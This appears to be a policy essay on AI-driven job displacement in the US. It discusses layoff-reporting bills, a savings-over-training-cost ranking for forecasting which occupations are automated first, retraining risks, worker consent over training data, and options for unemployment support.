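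New York's legislature also voted to require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on AI's effects, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The sponsors were still urging the governor to sign the bill in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The federal *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in November 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026. Neither had become law by early December.

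Supporters of tracking job losses want Congress to know what is happening before it legislates. Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025) says "Good policy starts with good data." The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the state's law because of compliance costs and possible penalties. A more basic objection is that employers decide what to report. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, 21% of its total, while New York's notices attributed none to AI. An employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed thinks a checkbox will reveal little without clear rules on what counts.

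Even if employers filled out layoff notices honestly, the notices would miss most of what payroll data have shown so far, which is less hiring of young people and few dismissals. They would also miss small employers, because 100,000 small firms could each stop employing their one bookkeeper without any of them holding a mass layoff. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that experts think AI may change people's tasks more than it causes mass unemployment.

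A statistical agency would learn more by tracking new hires and starting pay by occupation and age, and by measuring AI use per worker, with automation counted separately from assistance. Senator Mark Warner (2026) has urged the Labor Department, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau to collect and publish more data on AI and work. Payroll records would suit this purpose better than an annual survey because they show a hiring slump within months.

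The agency should also track the price of training. If the price of a practice task and its grader fell from $2,000 to $200 in a year, and other training costs fell as fast, an occupation with a tenth of the savings of a larger one would be automated only about a year after it. If costs fell slowly, the gap would be decades. The agency could not foresee such a change from employment figures, which reflect only the systems that employers have already bought.

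### A list ranked by savings over training cost

An agency can't tell from exposure scores when developers will find an occupation worth automating. Dividing each occupation's expected savings by its training cost could give at least a rough date. For example, data entry keyers and proofreaders score 71 and 69 on Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index, above bookkeeping clerks at 62. If the training cost were the same for all three and halved every year, the timing model would put bookkeeping clerks first, with data entry keyers about 3.6 years behind them and proofreaders almost eight years behind them.

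An agency that had trusted this list would have missed the early losses among proofreaders. The list places them too late partly because it assumes that training costs are the same for every occupation, whereas general language models learn to correct text with little extra training. If training a model to proofread cost a hundredth as much as training one to do bookkeeping, proofreaders would be automated little more than a year after bookkeepers.

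Better cost estimates would therefore improve the list more than better wage data. An agency could ask developers how much they spend on practice tasks for each kind of work, though they would probably object to revealing their plans. It could also publish total wages for each work activity, which no agency does now.

One argument against publishing any such list is that it could lead students to avoid an occupation that employers still need, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. A guess about training costs would also add to the uncertainty already in the exposure scores.

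If an occupation's size has no effect on when it is automated, a list that uses size to predict the order will be useless, but data on hiring, pay and AI use will still show who is losing work. An agency that publishes such a list could limit the harm from errors by giving a range of dates for each occupation and checking it against employment data each year.

### Retraining for the next job in line

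Many of the recent bills in Congress would pay for training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would tax large technology companies to fund job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. Its supporters include the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers. Warner has proposed a tax incentive for employers whose training leads to recognized credentials.

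What happened to telephone operators is some reason to help experienced workers in particular. Young women could choose a different career before they started, but operators over 25 had already spent years learning a job that disappeared. Feigenbaum and Gross didn't study a training program, so their findings don't show that retraining would have helped these operators.

Which occupation displaced workers retrain for is a bigger problem than who pays for the retraining. The quickest course usually leads to a similar occupation, which is also where a developer can reuse the most AI training. Suppose AI takes over bookkeeping and the clerks retrain as tax preparers. If training AI costs the same for both occupations and that cost halves every year, the clerks would have about four years before AI took over tax preparation too. If 90% of the AI's bookkeeping training carried over, they would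 have about eight months, which is shorter than many courses.

Some telephone operators made a move like this. Of the 33 women in the 1933 report who found work outside the telephone company, seven ran switchboards for other businesses. They may have chosen well, since the number of switchboard operators outside the telephone industry rose from about 23,000 in 1930 to 41,000 in 1940. A job that is next in line for automation can still last for decades if automation is slow.

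Safer retraining courses would prepare people for work that they can learn easily but that AI can't yet do, which is often physical. But home health and personal care aides earn about a third less than bookkeeping clerks. Small occupations can also be safer if the cost of training AI to do them is high, but they can't absorb many workers. If a tenth of bookkeeping clerks retrained as court reporters, they would outnumber the existing court reporters by about nine to one.

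If the ordering is wrong, a program that moves people out of bookkeeping early could make them worse off. Official projections show only a small fall in bookkeeping jobs by 2035, so most clerks might give up years of experience unnecessarily. Training that is accepted in several occupations is less risky, as is paying for a course only after someone has lost a job or found an employer willing to hire them once they finish it. Both options lose some of the head start that a correct forecast would provide.

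### Who controls the records of work

Workers can try to influence the order of automation by controlling the records that developers train on. In April 2026, Meta announced that it would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI models. The company argued that "our models need real examples of how people actually use" computers, and said it would use the data for nothing else. More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the program, according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). By June, Meta was letting staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption.

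Meta's employees at least knew about the logging. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes an investigation by three universities which found that common monitoring programs had passed workers' names, email addresses and other data to hundreds of outside companies without clearly saying so. California's new laws restrict AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects data from the nervous system, but they don't cover a simple log of how someone fills in a spreadsheet.

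Actors and screenwriters have gone further than most workers by bargaining over AI collectively, and both groups ratified four-year contracts in 2026. Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) reports that union leaders say the actors' deal protects them against synthetic performers. According to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), 91.42% of returned ballots supported the deal. A limit on synthetic performers restricts how studios can use a finished AI system, while a right over training data would apply before the system is trained, by letting performers refuse to supply recordings or charge for them.

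The case for paying workers is that their skill goes into the system while the developer keeps the profit. How much they would receive depends on whether the developer buys tasks or pays a royalty. Mercor trained its model for office work on 1,928 tasks. If a developer bought that many bookkeeping tasks at $2,000 each and shared the money among all 1.4 million US bookkeeping clerks, each would get less than $3. Even with 100 times as many tasks, each clerk would get a single payment of only about $275. A royalty could be worth more. In the earlier example, where a developer charges employers $3,600 a year for each worker, a 10% royalty would come to $360 a year per worker for as long as employers used the system.

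Individual consent gives workers little bargaining power, because the developer needs examples from only some of them. If most bookkeepers refused, it could hire the few who agreed, just as AI developers already pay lawyers to write practice tasks. A union that negotiated for everyone would have more leverage, unless the developer could generate its own examples. Refusal should therefore work best where the results of the work are hard to check and only a few organizations hold the records.

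Paying for records can also slow automation. If it doubled the total training cost, automation would come one year later when costs halve every year and 6.6 years later when they fall by 10% a year. Workers may favor payments because of this delay, but customers would wait longer for cheaper services.

Companies that want better systems have the opposite interest, and some already pool data. Shared records would let smaller developers compete, which could lower prices, and would make it cheaper to build systems for occupations that are otherwise too small to attract a developer. They would also give workers in those occupations less time to prepare. A government could try to keep some of the benefits of sharing while helping displaced workers, by charging developers for access to pooled records and spending the money on those workers.

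The argument that worker consent can delay automation depends on the prediction that AI will take over data-rich work first. If developers don't need workers' records, withholding them won't protect anyone's job. The privacy argument for consent is stronger because an employee can reasonably object to having every keystroke recorded even if no AI system ever learns to do her job.

### Support for some occupations or for everyone

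In October 2026, Senate Democrats proposed broad support through Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which would set federal minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now. Wyden argues that Congress should repair the system before the next economic crisis. The bill was still a proposal when Blake described it.

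A trigger based on the overall unemployment rate responds badly if AI takes over one occupation at a time. The US labor force has about 170 million people, so if every bookkeeping clerk lost their job at once, the unemployment rate would rise by less than one percentage point. The clerks would get no extra weeks of benefits unless the rate was already close to 8.5%. Graduates who never get hired could also miss out, because unemployment insurance normally requires previous earnings. How much the bill would help them depends on how far it widens coverage.

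Support for named occupations could start earlier and offer more to each person. A government might top up the pay of bookkeeping clerks over 50 who take lower-paid jobs. The telephone evidence supports aiming help at people already in the job, since they had the largest lasting losses. Young women in the 1920s and 1930s also lost openings as operators, but most found other jobs, so it would be risky to design help only around today's hiring data, in which young people look worst off.

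However, someone has to choose the occupations. A list based on wage bills would include bookkeeping clerks, most of whom may keep their jobs, and leave out proofreaders, many of whom have already lost theirs. Workers in large occupations also have more votes, so politicians would have a reason to keep those occupations on the list after the evidence changed. The list would also miss people whom AI harms indirectly, such as home care aides whose pay stagnates because displaced office workers apply for the same jobs.

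The speed of automation also matters. A law that named occupations one by one could easily fall behind if training costs collapsed. The federal reporting bill, which would only collect information, had already spent more than a year in Congress by December 2026. If training costs fell slowly, Congress would have decades to add occupations as the evidence came in.

A compromise would base the extra support on observed job losses instead of a forecast. For example, workers could qualify for longer benefits if employment in their occupation fell by at least 15% in five years. Proofreaders would have qualified because their employment fell by a third between 2019 and 2024, while dishwashers, whose employment fell by 8%, would not. Nobody would have to prove that AI caused the losses, which seems hard to do, judging by New York's empty layoff notices. Support would come later than it would with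 a correct forecast, and survey errors could wrongly include or exclude very small occupations. But the rule would work just as well if the order of automation were unrelated to wage bills.
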